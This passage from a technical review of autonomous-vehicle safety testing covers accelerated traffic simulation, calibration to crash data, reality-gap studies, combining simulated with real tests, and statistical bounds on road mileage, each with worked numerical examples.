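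Targeted testing almost always finds the roundabout fault but usually misses the car-following fault, which causes 50 times as many failures. Splitting the testing budget evenly between the two approaches would give a better than 90% chance of finding each fault. An even split seems a sensible default when nobody knows where the faults are.

### Simulating whole traffic

A tester can let the vehicle drive continuously through simulated traffic and count crashes per mile, instead of listing scenario types and measuring their frequencies. The traffic model and the vehicle's own driving then determine which situations arise and how often. But crashes are as rare in realistic simulated traffic as on the road.

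In 2021, Henry Liu, Shuo Feng and colleagues introduced a *naturalistic and adversarial driving environment*, in which the surrounding vehicles mostly drive like people but make dangerous manoeuvres more often. Their 2023 paper in *Nature* added dense reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network only on the moments when safety is at stake. The network then controls when a dangerous manoeuvre becomes more likely. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this makes estimating crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

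The latest version of the framework appeared in October 2026. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, call it the *Driving Intelligence Test* and choose the dangerous manoeuvres with a formula from the 2021 work:

1. Fit a traffic model to recorded driving. For each traffic state, which includes the positions and speeds of all vehicles, it gives the probability of every manoeuvre a surrounding vehicle might make.
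2. At each time step, calculate the *criticality* of every possible manoeuvre. This is its natural probability multiplied by the chance that it would lead to a crash with the tested vehicle.
3. Add up the criticalities for each surrounding vehicle and choose the vehicle with the highest total. If every total is zero, leave the traffic alone.
4. Draw the chosen vehicle's manoeuvre from a weighted average of its natural distribution and a distribution proportional to criticality. All other vehicles continue to behave naturally.
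5. Reweight the crashes, as in any importance sampling estimate.

Suppose a car in the next lane has three options, and the weighted average is 90% natural and 10% criticality:

| Manoeuvre | Natural probability | Chance of a crash | Criticality | Probability in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.9989 | 0 | 0 | 0.899 | 1.11 |
| Gentle cut-in | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.0176 | 0.057 |
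| Abrupt cut-in | 0.0001 | 0.5 | 0.00005 | 0.0834 | 0.0012 |

Abrupt cut-ins become 834 times as common, and a crash that follows one counts as 1/834 of a crash.

Changing only one vehicle, and only at critical moments, keeps most of the factors in the weight equal to 1. Weight collapse is then less likely than if the test changed every vehicle at every step, but it can still happen. In the example, an episode has a weight of almost 200 if it has 50 critical moments and the car stays in its lane at every one.

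The tested vehicle is a black box, so Liu and colleagues estimate the chance of a crash with a model of a human driver instead. If the human model handles a manoeuvre safely, that manoeuvre's criticality is zero, even if the tested vehicle would crash. The estimate can be unbiased only because the natural part of the average keeps such manoeuvres possible. But the test does not make them more frequent, so it is slowest to find the weaknesses that human drivers don't share. The formula printed in the paper leaves out the natural part, although the text describes the average.

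### Tuning human errors to match real crashes

A traffic model fitted to recordings of ordinary driving may produce too few crashes or the wrong kinds, because those recordings contain hardly any. Liu and colleagues therefore add human errors to the model. At each time step, every simulated driver has a small probability of ignoring one of the six nearest vehicles for a while. This one mechanism can produce dangerous cut-ins, red-light violations and conflicts at roundabouts. They base the errors on a US study of crash causes, which attributed about 41% of crashes to recognition errors, 33% to decision errors, 11% to performance errors and 7% to sleep-related factors.

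They then tune the error rates until the simulated crashes resemble the real ones. Write A₁₂ for the frequency of the first crash type that results from the second error, and I₂ for the factor by which they change that error's probability. The predicted frequency of the first crash type is

R₁ = A₁₁I₁ + A₁₂I₂ + …

An optimisation chooses the factors that minimise the total absolute difference between the predicted and real frequencies across all crash types.

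In a small example, overlooking the vehicle ahead causes 1.0 rear-end crashes and 0.2 angle crashes per million miles. Overlooking a crossing vehicle causes 0.6 angle crashes and no rear-end crashes. The real rates are 1.5 for rear-end crashes and 0.9 for angle crashes. Raising the rate of overlooking the vehicle ahead by half gives 1.5 rear-end crashes and 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 angle crashes. This matches both real rates, so the rate of overlooking a crossing vehicle can stay as it is.

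This calculation assumes that crashes increase in proportion to the rate of the error that causes them. This can fail when a crash requires two drivers to make the same kind of error at once. Increasing the error rate by half would multiply those crashes by 2.25 instead of 1.5. Liu and colleagues say that the proportionality holds only for small changes in the rates. They limit the factor applied to each rate to between 0.5 and 2, run the simulation again with the new rates, and repeat the calibration until the crash distribution settles.

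In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 2.93 crashes per million miles among simulated human drivers, close to the 3.00 in Michigan crash records from 2016 to 2021. Because they tuned the model to crash statistics, the match mostly shows that the tuning worked.

Different traffic models could produce the same human crash rate. Suppose simulated drivers make dangerous errors twice as often as real ones, but the drivers around them are twice as good at avoiding the resulting crashes. The human crash rate would be right, but a tested vehicle would face twice as many dangerous manoeuvres as on a real road, and its estimated crash rate could be about twice as high as it should be. To rule this out, researchers would have to compare near misses as well as crashes between the simulation and real traffic.

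### What the traffic tests found

Both TeraSim and the October 2026 study tested Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system, in a simulation of Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility:

| | Sun and colleagues, 2025 | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Test episodes | about 6,000 | about 3,500 |
| Autoware crashes per 1,000 miles | 4.16 | 3.01 |
| Human crashes per million miles, for comparison | 1.86 | 3.00 |
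| Autoware's rate divided by the human rate | about 2,200 | about 1,000 |

More than half of Autoware's large apparent improvement relative to human drivers comes from a change in the human figure. Autoware's estimated crash rate fell by 28%, while the human rate used for comparison rose by 61%. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a third human rate, about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles in the United States, which would put Autoware's newer estimate at about 1,400 times the human rate. The choice of baseline hardly matters for a system this far behind human drivers, but it would determine whether a vehicle with 2.5 crashes per million miles was rated safer or more dangerous than a person.

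The best comparison is probably with the simulated human drivers, who had 2.93 crashes per million miles, since the traffic and the definition of a crash are the same. Official crash records miss many minor collisions that nobody reports, whereas a simulator can count every contact.

The figure of 4.16 excludes crashes caused by perception errors, such as a missed pedestrian or a camera blinded by the sun, because Sun and colleagues gave Autoware's planner the true positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights. The 2026 simulations also bypassed perception. The complete system would probably crash more often in the same traffic. Sun and colleagues don't give a margin of error. The roads at Mcity are urban, with signalised intersections and roundabouts, so the figures can't be applied to highway driving.

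These experiments also don't show how well the method works for a safe vehicle. Autoware crashes 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, so plain simulation would produce 100 crashes, enough for a relative error of 10%, in about 33,000 miles. For a vehicle as safe as a human driver, it would take about 33 million miles. The method's speedup is much more useful for the safer vehicle, but crashes that the method fails to sample would also be harder to notice.

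Both figures include crashes that another driver started. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, a vehicle cuts in abruptly and Autoware brakes to a stop, then accelerates so slowly that the vehicle behind runs into it. Counting such crashes makes sense because a vehicle that other drivers often hit is a risk even if it is never legally at fault. Liu and colleagues found a related weakness at roundabouts, where Autoware had the right of way but reacted to aggressive drivers only once they had entered its path.

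In another case, a vehicle moved slightly into Autoware's path at a small roundabout. Autoware tried to plan a new path and got stuck. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, so a tester with a fixed list of roundabout scenarios could easily have missed it. Liu and colleagues reported the fault, and the developers fixed it. The researchers also drove a real car running Autoware around the Mcity track among virtual vehicles and saw a similar variety of crashes, again with perception bypassed.

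The framework includes a second test, the *Behavioral Competency Test*. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the first version of the work, called it the Driver Licensing Test. It covers 14 skills, and Autoware passed six. Autoware collided in 79% of runs in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk, and in 2.6% of runs in which it made an unprotected left turn. These percentages don't show which weakness causes more crashes on the road, because the test deliberately includes many difficult cases and doesn't account for how often each situation occurs. The test is useful as a minimum standard, like a driving test for people.

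### Measuring volume instead of probability

All these estimates need a lot of data. According to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), accelerated testing methods typically require fully specified prior distributions, detailed data or validated simulation models. In *Towards Full-Scenario Safety Evaluation of Automated Vehicles*, Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose avoiding this requirement by measuring the share of possible scenarios that are dangerous, regardless of how probable each is.

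They describe most driving situations with at most three lanes and six surrounding vehicles. A scenario x consists of the starting state and everything the other vehicles do. It counts as dangerous, F(x) = 1, if the time-to-collision falls to a chosen threshold. The measure is

dangerous share = ∫ F(x) dx / ∫ dx

The failure probability has p(x) inside the first integral and no denominator. Leaving out p(x) weights every scenario equally, so dangerous scenarios are no longer rare and a million random samples are plenty. In a five-second car-following test, 17% of scenarios were dangerous at a one-second threshold.

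Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the volume may have no physical meaning, since it includes many dangerous scenarios that no vehicle could avoid. They say it still allows a fair comparison because every vehicle faces the same scenarios. When two vehicles are compared, scenarios that are dangerous for both cancel out, so only those that are dangerous for one but not the other affect the ranking. If those scenarios are about equally probable, the volume and the crash rate rank the vehicles in the same order. The researchers argue that this is approximately true of highly automated vehicles, which differ mainly in rare borderline cases.

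The weak point is the inference that rare scenarios are about equally probable. A scenario that occurs once in a million miles and one that occurs once in a billion are both rare, but the first is a thousand times more frequent. Suppose one vehicle fails in 2% of the scenario space, in situations that occur once in a billion miles in total, and another fails in a different 1%, in situations that occur once in a million. Comparing failure volumes would rank the second vehicle as safer, although it crashes a thousand times as often. Giving every scenario equal weight means assuming a uniform operational scenario distribution, which no real road has.

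The result also depends on the limits of the scenario space. Zhou and colleagues drew starting gaps between 5 and 100 metres. If they had allowed gaps up to 200 metres and the added scenarios had all been safe, the dangerous share would have fallen by about half without any change to the vehicles.

Zhou and colleagues' own ranking is a reason for caution. They compared the adaptive cruise control of six production vehicles, using simple models fitted to recorded drives. The vehicle ranked safest also had by far the shortest desired following time, 0.47 seconds (14 metres at 30 metres per second), compared with 1.4 to 2.4 seconds for the others. They suggest that it did well because its controller reacts strongly to differences in speed.

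That may be part of the explanation, but the test also does not measure the risk of the short gap. Every vehicle starts from the same range of gaps, whatever gap it would normally keep. According to the fitted model, the top-ranked vehicle closes excess distance very slowly. If it is 50 metres too far back and travelling at the same speed as the vehicle ahead, it accelerates at only 0.05 metres per second squared and gains less than a metre in five seconds. The test therefore ends long before the vehicle reaches the short gap it would keep for much of its time in steady traffic. A longer simulation in realistic traffic would include that driving and could change the ranking.

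## Whether a simulated probability holds on the road

A crash rate measured in simulated traffic can be wrong about real roads however many miles the simulation covers. Zhao and colleagues split the error into three parts. Write θₛ for the true failure probability in the simulator and θᵣ for the true failure probability on the road. A tester knows neither, and has only an estimate Eₛ from simulated runs and an estimate Eᵣ from road tests. The difference between the estimates is

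Eₛ − Eᵣ = (Eₛ − θₛ) + (θₛ − θᵣ) + (θᵣ − Eᵣ)

- Eₛ − θₛ is the sampling error of the simulation, which shrinks as the tester adds simulated runs.
- θₛ − θᵣ is the bias of the simulator, which stays the same until someone improves the simulator.
- θᵣ − Eᵣ is the sampling error of the road tests, which shrinks only with more road tests.

Importance sampling and staged sampling reduce the simulation's sampling error but not the other two parts of the error. In the toy example, where a vehicle collides when a standard normal sensor error exceeds 4, importance sampling with 45,000 runs gives a failure probability of 3.2 in 100,000, with a relative error of about 1%. But if the real sensor's errors have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1, the failure probability on the road is about 43 in 100,000, more than 13 times the tester's estimate. A faster sampler would narrow the estimate's margin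 of error but would not correct this discrepancy.

### Where the bias comes from

The model of sensor errors is one source of bias. In the toy example, a 1% increase in the standard deviation of the errors raises the failure probability by about 17%. If a tester takes 50 measurements of the sensor and finds a standard deviation of 1, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.84 to 1.25. Over that interval, the failure probability ranges from less than 1 in a million to 660 in a million. Estimating the failure probability with a relative error of 10% would take about 14,000 independent measurements, even if the errors were exactly normal.

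If the readings aren't exactly normally distributed, the problem is worse. Suppose one reading in 1,000 comes from a camera facing low sun, and those readings have a standard deviation of 4. They add 16 in 100,000 to the failure probability, five times as much as all the ordinary readings. Yet they raise the overall standard deviation by less than 1%, and a set of 500 measurements has a 61% chance of containing none of them.

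The behaviour of other road users is harder to model than a sensor. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Simulating the Unseen* that simulated drivers miss much of the range of human error, even when their behaviour varies at random. When an obstacle suddenly appears, some people brake hard, some swerve and some freeze, and their reaction can determine whether there is a crash.

They also object that simulators nearly always vary physical conditions independently, so dangerous combinations come up too rarely. Suppose a slippery road, poor visibility and a driver who brakes late each occur 1% of the time. If they are independent, all three coincide in one case in a million. Now suppose that all three occur only in heavy rain, which falls 5% of the time, and that each then has a 20% chance. Each still occurs 1% of the time overall, but all three coincide in 1 case in 2,500, 400 times as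 often.

Many simulations also skip perception and give the planner the true positions of everything around it, as the tests of Autoware in simulated traffic did. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) combined a detailed simulator with a simplified one to save computing time. For Autoware Mini, a smaller version of Autoware, the simplified simulator supplied true positions instead of laser-scanner data and used simpler vehicle physics. Tests of emergency braking ran about 1.8 times as fast, but a scenario that was safe in the simplified simulator could fail in the detailed one, or the reverse. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to predict whether the two simulators would agree, and used the simplified one only when agreement was likely.

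When failures are rare, the share of all scenarios on which two simulators agree can overstate how well they agree about failures. If each simulator produced failures in 2% of scenarios, they could agree on 96% of all scenarios without having a single failure in common.

Finally, a simulation assigns a probability of zero to any hazard that nobody modelled. If a ladder falls off a truck in one run in 10,000 and causes a crash half the time, it adds 5 in 100,000 to the failure probability, more than the toy vehicle's entire simulated risk. A tester can try several values for the spread of the sensor errors to see how much it matters, but can't do the same for a hazard that nobody has thought of.

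### Checking the simulator against road tests

Zhao and colleagues propose a measure of how well a simulator reproduces real risk, which they call *Risk Estimation Fidelity*. A simulator has (ε, α) fidelity if

Pr(|Eₛ − Eᵣ| < ε) > 1 − α

Here ε is the largest difference the tester will tolerate, and 1 − α is the required confidence. The tester runs a fixed number of scenarios on the road and then comparable ones in the simulator. If the simulator fails the check, the tester adds simulated runs. If more runs don't help, engineers improve the simulator and the tester repeats the check. If the simulator still fails, the tester reports the smallest ε at which it would pass.

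In their worked example, the failure is a near miss, ε is 0.02 and the required confidence is 95%. The road tests produce 17 near misses in 500 scenarios, a rate of 0.034, and the simulator produces 45 in 2,000, a rate of 0.0225. The difference is −0.0115, and its standard error is

√(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2,000) ≈ 0.0088

A normal distribution with this centre and spread has 83% of its area between −0.02 and 0.02, so the simulator fails the check. The measured rates are close enough, but the sampling error is too large to be confident that the true rates are.

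The example then doubles the simulated runs to 4,000, which produce 102 near misses, and the confidence rises to 91%. Most of that gain comes from the simulated rate, which happened to move closer to the road rate. If it had stayed at 0.0225, doubling the runs would have raised the confidence only to 84%, and unlimited runs only to 85%. About 86% of the variance in the original comparison comes from the 500 road scenarios, and more simulated runs can't reduce that part.

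Engineers then improve the simulator, which now produces 58 near misses in 2,000 runs and just passes the check. The tester runs it 50,000 times and reports a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. This interval covers only the simulation's sampling error. The check allowed a difference of 2 percentage points between simulator and road, about 14 times the interval's margin of error, so a reader who applied the interval to the road would be far too confident. If engineers adjust the simulator until it matches the same 500 road scenarios, the match is partly a result of those adjustments, so a fair check needs new road tests.

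The check has little power when failures are very rare because, as Zhao and colleagues warn, a small road sample will then usually contain none. In 500 road runs, the toy vehicle would have no collisions 98% of the time. With ε at 0.02, a simulator with the correct failure probability would then pass, but so would one that put it at 1 in 1,000 and one in which the vehicle could never crash. For the check to be useful, ε has to be smaller than the failure probability. Confirming the toy vehicle's failure probability to within about half its value, with 95% confidence, would take about 16 collisions, or 500,000 road runs. Zhao and colleagues add that their normal approximation also breaks down for rare failures. They suggest combining the statistics with other evidence, such as the quality of the simulator's physical models, but leave the method to future work.

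Counting near misses, as their example does, avoids the shortage of failures, but according to Li, Cao and colleagues, the relation between near misses and crashes changes with the traffic situation and the threshold that defines a near miss. Many encounters with a time-to-collision below 1.5 seconds end safely. They consider such measures reliable for ranking situations by severity, but not for calculating absolute risk. A simulator that reproduces the near-miss rate may therefore still get the crash rate wrong.

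### What matched tests have found

The direct way to measure the reality gap is to run the same test in a simulator and on a physical vehicle. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, searched 4,195 publications and found 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap. Of these, 132 compare simulation directly with reality, but often using camera images or laser scans. Only 34 studies report safety outcomes, such as collision rates or time-to-collision. None treats localisation, the vehicle's estimate of its own position, as the main aspect of the gap, although seven include it among their specific targets.

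A more realistic image makes a simulated test more accurate only if it changes what the software does and, as a result, whether the test ends in failure. Sixty-one studies use metrics from at least two of four families (sensing, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes), and only three use all four. Even those three may not trace how an error in one family leads to an error in the next. The large literature on the reality gap therefore provides little direct evidence about how the gap affects failure probabilities.

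Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, provide some of that evidence. They ran Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving system, in a full-size Lincoln sedan on a California test track and in a detailed digital copy of the track. The car turned right at an intersection while a pedestrian dummy started to cross, paused and then continued. A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. About 2% of 1,294 simulated runs were unsafe.

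The researchers repeated seven of the simulated cases on the track, in 23 runs. Two of the cases had been unsafe in simulation, and 5 of their 8 track runs were unsafe, including one in which the car hit the pedestrian dummy. The other five cases had been safe in simulation, and 14 of their 15 track runs were safe. In the other run, the car came within 1.94 metres of the pedestrian, compared with 5.85 metres in simulation.

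For finding dangerous cases to try on a track, this is a good result. For estimating a probability it is less reassuring. Write a for the share of simulated failures that also fail in reality, and b for the share of simulated successes that fail in reality. Then

θᵣ = θₛ × a + (1 − θₛ) × b

Setting θₛ = 2%, a = 5/8 and b = 1/15 gives 7.8%, nearly four times the simulated figure. This figure is not a usable estimate of the car's risk, because b is based on a single unsafe run and the researchers deliberately chose three of the five safe cases from near the edge of the unsafe region. But about 84% of the calculated risk comes from scenarios that were safe in simulation, because there are so many of them.

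The rarer the failures, the more b, the probability that a simulated-safe scenario fails in reality, matters. If the simulated failure probability is 1 in 100,000, b also has to be below about 1 in 100,000, or failures that the simulator misses will outnumber those it predicts. By the rule of 3/n, demonstrating this would take 300,000 real runs of simulated-safe scenarios without a failure. Repeating simulated crashes on a test track helps estimate a, the probability that a simulated failure also happens in reality, but not b.

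Fremont and colleagues also fed the conditions recorded in four track runs back into the simulator. At their worst points, the simulated paths differed from the real ones by roughly 5 to 11 metres or seconds, on a measure that combines errors in position and timing. They concluded that their simulator alone was not yet accurate enough to provide guarantees about the real car. More track tests would have helped, but about eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to complete around 25 runs.

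### A small car and its digital twin

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) used a small indoor car with a camera and a depth sensor to test two kinds of driving software under closely matched conditions. One was modular, with separate parts for perception, planning and control. The other was an end-to-end model, a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering and speed. They also tried *mixed reality*, in which the real car drives while the computer inserts virtual objects into its sensor data. They counted a collision or leaving the track as a failure.

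| Software and situation | Failures, real car | Failures, simulation | Failures, mixed reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles on and just after a bend | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, obstacles on and just after a bend | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

For the modular software, the researchers traced the difference to perception. When they gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles, the real and simulated cars both completed all eight runs, and the average difference between their paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25. The difference fell despite substantial errors in the simulator's physics. With the same throttle, the simulated car travelled 30% too far, and its left turns were 45% too tight. Simulations that bypass perception may therefore leave out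 the errors that cause the crashes.

Simulation gave the wrong outcome in every run of the end-to-end model across its two situations in the table. The failure rates were still moderately close, at 5 of 8 simulated runs and 3 of 8 real ones, because the errors went in opposite directions and partly cancelled out. They may not cancel out in other scenarios. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their measure, noting that two failure rates can be close even when the failures behind them are very different.

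Mixed reality reproduced the number of failures in every row, which makes it a promising way to check a simulator. However, it requires a real vehicle and runs no faster than real time. The samples are also small, and even zero failures in eight runs is compatible with a failure probability of up to 31%. We also can't infer how large the gap is for a truck on a highway from tests of a slow car in a laboratory.

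### The critics' case

Some critics doubt that current tests can support strong safety claims. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, describe two ways a test can mislead. In a *false rejection*, the vehicle fails a scenario it could not have handled with its normal braking and steering. In a *false acceptance*, the vehicle passes because the test demands too little. For instance, if the vehicle reaches a green light without having to change speed, the tester can't tell whether it was driving carefully or recklessly.

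The critics' deeper objection is that testers often assume two properties that the software may lack. The first, which the critics call *rationality*, is that a vehicle which passes a hard test will also pass easier ones. The second, *determinacy*, is that a vehicle which completes a manoeuvre would complete it from any point along the way. The critics tested eight open-source autopilots and found that most lacked these properties. They conclude that strong enough guarantees are impossible with the current state of the art, and recommend designing autopilots to have both properties.

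How much this weakens a failure probability depends on the method that produced it. The upper limit by Arief and colleagues and the worst-case noise argument for the truck planner both assume something close to rationality, that a more extreme disturbance is never safer. The results on the eight autopilots are good reason to distrust both unless the tester has checked this assumption for the software being tested. Plain sampling and importance sampling don't need the assumption, because they count failures wherever they occur. Importance sampling is still harder with irregular software, because the failures may be scattered over many small regions that a proposal distribution can miss.

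False rejections also matter less when estimating a probability than in a pass-or-fail test. An unavoidable crash belongs in the crash rate, and it distorts the estimate only if the disturbance model makes it happen too often in the simulated traffic.

The criticism from Li, Cao and colleagues is harder to answer. They argue that a simulator can match overall traffic statistics and still miss the kinds of collision that kill people, because developers usually validate it by total distance driven rather than by which dangerous combinations of conditions it covers. Importance sampling cannot correct this, because it can only reweight combinations that the simulator produces. The missing risk is hard to measure because this would require the crash data whose scarcity led developers to use simulation.

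### Comparing versions and calibrating to crashes

One reply is that developers often only need to compare two versions of the software, and a simulator that is wrong in the same way for both may still rank them correctly. Suppose the toy vehicle collides when the error exceeds 4 and an improved version collides only above 4.5. The improved version is about nine times safer under the simulator's standard deviation of 1, and about five times safer under the correct value of 1.2. The simulator therefore ranks the versions correctly even though both of its probabilities are far too low.

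Comparing two systems in simulation works only if the simulator's errors affect both in the same way. In the small-car experiment they did not. With obstacles on the bend, the modular software never failed in simulation but failed half the time on the real track, while the end-to-end model always failed in simulation and never failed on the track. A developer who chose by simulation would have picked the modular software, which was worse on the track. Comparison is much safer for two versions that share the same perception software and differ only in something like how early they brake. The mapping study similarly distinguishes between finding failures, comparing versions and estimating risk on the road, which each require different evidence.

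Another reply is to calibrate the simulator to crash data. Li, Cao and colleagues themselves propose using real crash rates to guide which scenes a simulator generates, and Liu and colleagues tuned the error rates of simulated human drivers to crash records. This can correct how dangerous the simulated traffic is overall, but the records need correcting first because police reports miss 30% to 40% of minor or non-injury crashes. If 35% are missing, the true number of these crashes is about 1.5 times the recorded one. Human crash records also contain no information about how an automated vehicle's cameras or software fail, so the tester needs crash data from the automated fleet for that.

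### Estimates that combine simulated and real tests

A more rigorous reply is to treat the simulator as biased from the start and measure its error with a small number of paired tests. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, use a statistical method called *control variates*. The tester has n scenarios with both a real result F and a simulated result G, and k further scenarios with only a simulated result G′. The estimate of the real average is

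average of (F − βG) over the n pairs + average of βG′ over the k simulations

When β is 1, the estimate is the average simulated result plus the average of the real result minus the simulated result in the paired tests. If a simulator always puts other vehicles 2 metres too far away, the correction removes those 2 metres. The estimate is unbiased for any fixed β, even with a bad simulator, as long as both sets of scenarios are drawn at random from the driving conditions of interest.

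The quality of the simulator determines how much real testing the method saves. With the best β, the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × (1 − ρ² × k/(k + n)) × Var(F)

where ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. Without simulation, the variance would be Var(F)/n. The simulator therefore has to predict which scenarios turn out better or worse than average, but it can be wrong about the average itself.

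Luo and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, tried this with recorded drives and a simulator that reconstructs the scenes. They estimated the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections from 138 paired drives and 781 extra simulations, and the real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.995. The variance of the estimate fell by 82.9%, so matching its precision without the simulator would have taken 807 real drives. In a test on a four-legged robot, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance barely changed. Training a model to predict the real result from the simulated one and the commanded speed raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance still fell by only about 6% overall, partly because the training used up some of the paired tests.

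*Prediction-powered inference* is a closely related method that uses a few labelled examples to correct a large number of predictions. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) applies it to robots, using paired trials to make the correction and accounting for that correction in the confidence interval. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) applies control variates separately in the neighbourhood of each scenario. A local correction would suit a case like the end-to-end driving model, where a single correction would have been wrong because simulation was too pessimistic on the bend and too optimistic in the unfamiliar room.

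These methods are the best answer to simulator bias for quantities that vary in every drive, such as following distance, but they are less useful for crashes. If none of the 138 paired drives contains a real crash, F is zero in all of them, so the estimated β is zero and the estimated crash probability is zero whatever happens in the simulator. Even with enough paired crashes, the reduction in variance depends on how many of the real crashes the simulator reproduces. If real and simulated crashes are equally rare and half of the real ones also occur in the paired simulation, the correlation is about 0.5, and even unlimited simulation reduces the variance by only 25%.

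An almost perfect simulator would help much more. With a correlation of 0.995 between real and simulated crashes, estimating the toy vehicle's failure probability with a relative error of 10% would take about 32,000 real runs instead of 3.2 million. But for a correlation that high, the simulator must reproduce nearly every real crash and produce almost no false ones. Luo and colleagues compared two kinds of simulation, one in which the other vehicles reacted and one in which they did not. Even between these, the correlation for how often the time-to-collision fell below one second at intersections was only about 0.43. They also note that their method estimates averages, not the risk of extreme outcomes, and that real test drives are rarely random samples because companies tend to collect the situations they find interesting.

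## What road mileage can prove and whether it can check a simulator

Paired tests rarely include a real crash, so they do little to correct a simulated crash probability. A fleet that carries passengers every day covers far more miles and does have crashes. In principle, researchers could use its record to estimate how safe the vehicle is without relying on a simulator, and to check whether an earlier simulated estimate was right.

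Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how long such a record has to be. They treat each mile as a trial and apply the zero-failure bound, or rule of 3/n. Americans had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle is no worse takes 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the mileage for more common events and stronger claims:

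| | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| Miles without an event to show a rate no worse than this | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Miles to measure this rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Miles to show that a vehicle 20% safer than humans is safer | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

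The mileage in the last row gives the test an 80% chance of succeeding. Demonstrating a larger improvement takes fewer miles. By the same method, a vehicle that halves the death rate needs about 1.1 billion miles instead of 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their vehicles safe through road tests alone before selling them, and listed simulation among the methods that would have to supplement those tests.

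### What the calculation assumes

The bound assumes that the failure rate is constant and that miles are independent of one another. Software updates break the first assumption. Suppose a fleet drives 275 million miles without a death, split equally among ten successive software versions. The record bounds the average death rate of the ten versions. The newest version has driven only 27.5 million miles, so the upper bound on its own rate is about 11 deaths per 100 million miles, ten times the human rate.

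Miles are also not independent when the same cars drive the same streets. A vehicle that handles a confusing junction correctly will probably do so again the next day, so we learn little more from a thousand passes than from the first few. Similarly, one faulty update can put every car in the fleet at risk at once.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, accept a constant rate as a first approximation in some cases. For example, a vehicle may have a simple backup system that brings it to a safe stop and stays the same when engineers retrain the main software. If the backup largely determines how often the vehicle crashes, the crash rate may stay fairly steady across updates.

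### What simulation can add before the first mile

The zero-failure bound ignores the evidence of safety that engineers usually have before road testing begins. A Bayesian analysis can include this evidence by starting from a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, and updating it as miles accumulate. But when deaths are this rare, the answer depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail.

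Zhao and colleagues therefore use *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only a few beliefs about the failure rate, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the least favourable answer. In their main example, the assessor has confidence θ that the death rate per mile is no higher than an engineering goal ε. For a record without deaths, the worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above p, the rate that the assessor wants to rule out. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the true rate is at most p is

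θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Let p be the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and let the goal be a vehicle 100 times safer. An assessor who is 90% confident that the vehicle meets the goal starts with a 10% doubt. A vehicle just worse than a human driver would get through 69 million miles without a death about 47% of the time, whereas one that meets the goal would do so more than 99% of the time. After 69 million miles without a death, the doubt has therefore shrunk to 5%. The same formula gives the mileage for other starting points:

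| Prior confidence that the goal is met | Death-free miles for 95% confidence of matching humans |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 70% | 194 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Simulation can help by raising θ, but it would have to support a very strong claim. By the zero-failure bound, it takes about 21 billion simulated miles without a death to be 90% confident that the vehicle meets this goal even in the simulator. The simulated death rate also has to be accurate. If engineers are sure that the simulated vehicle meets the goal but only 70% sure that the simulator can be trusted about deaths, a cautious θ is 70%, and the road test grows to 194 million miles. More simulation would not shorten the road test. In the last row of the table, no road test is needed because the assessor has already assumed what the test was meant to show.

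Also, no number of death-free miles can support a claim that the death rate is below the goal, ε. The assessor hasn't said how likely rates below ε are, so the worst-case prior gives them zero probability.

With θ at 90%, a single death raises the requirement for matching humans from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, compared with about 435 million under the classical bound. Both one-death figures come from applying the published formulas to this case. After a death, the worst prior is one in which a vehicle that meets the goal almost never kills anyone, so the death counts strongly against the belief that the vehicle meets the goal. Zhao and colleagues defend this severity as a way to keep unjustified optimism out of the prior.

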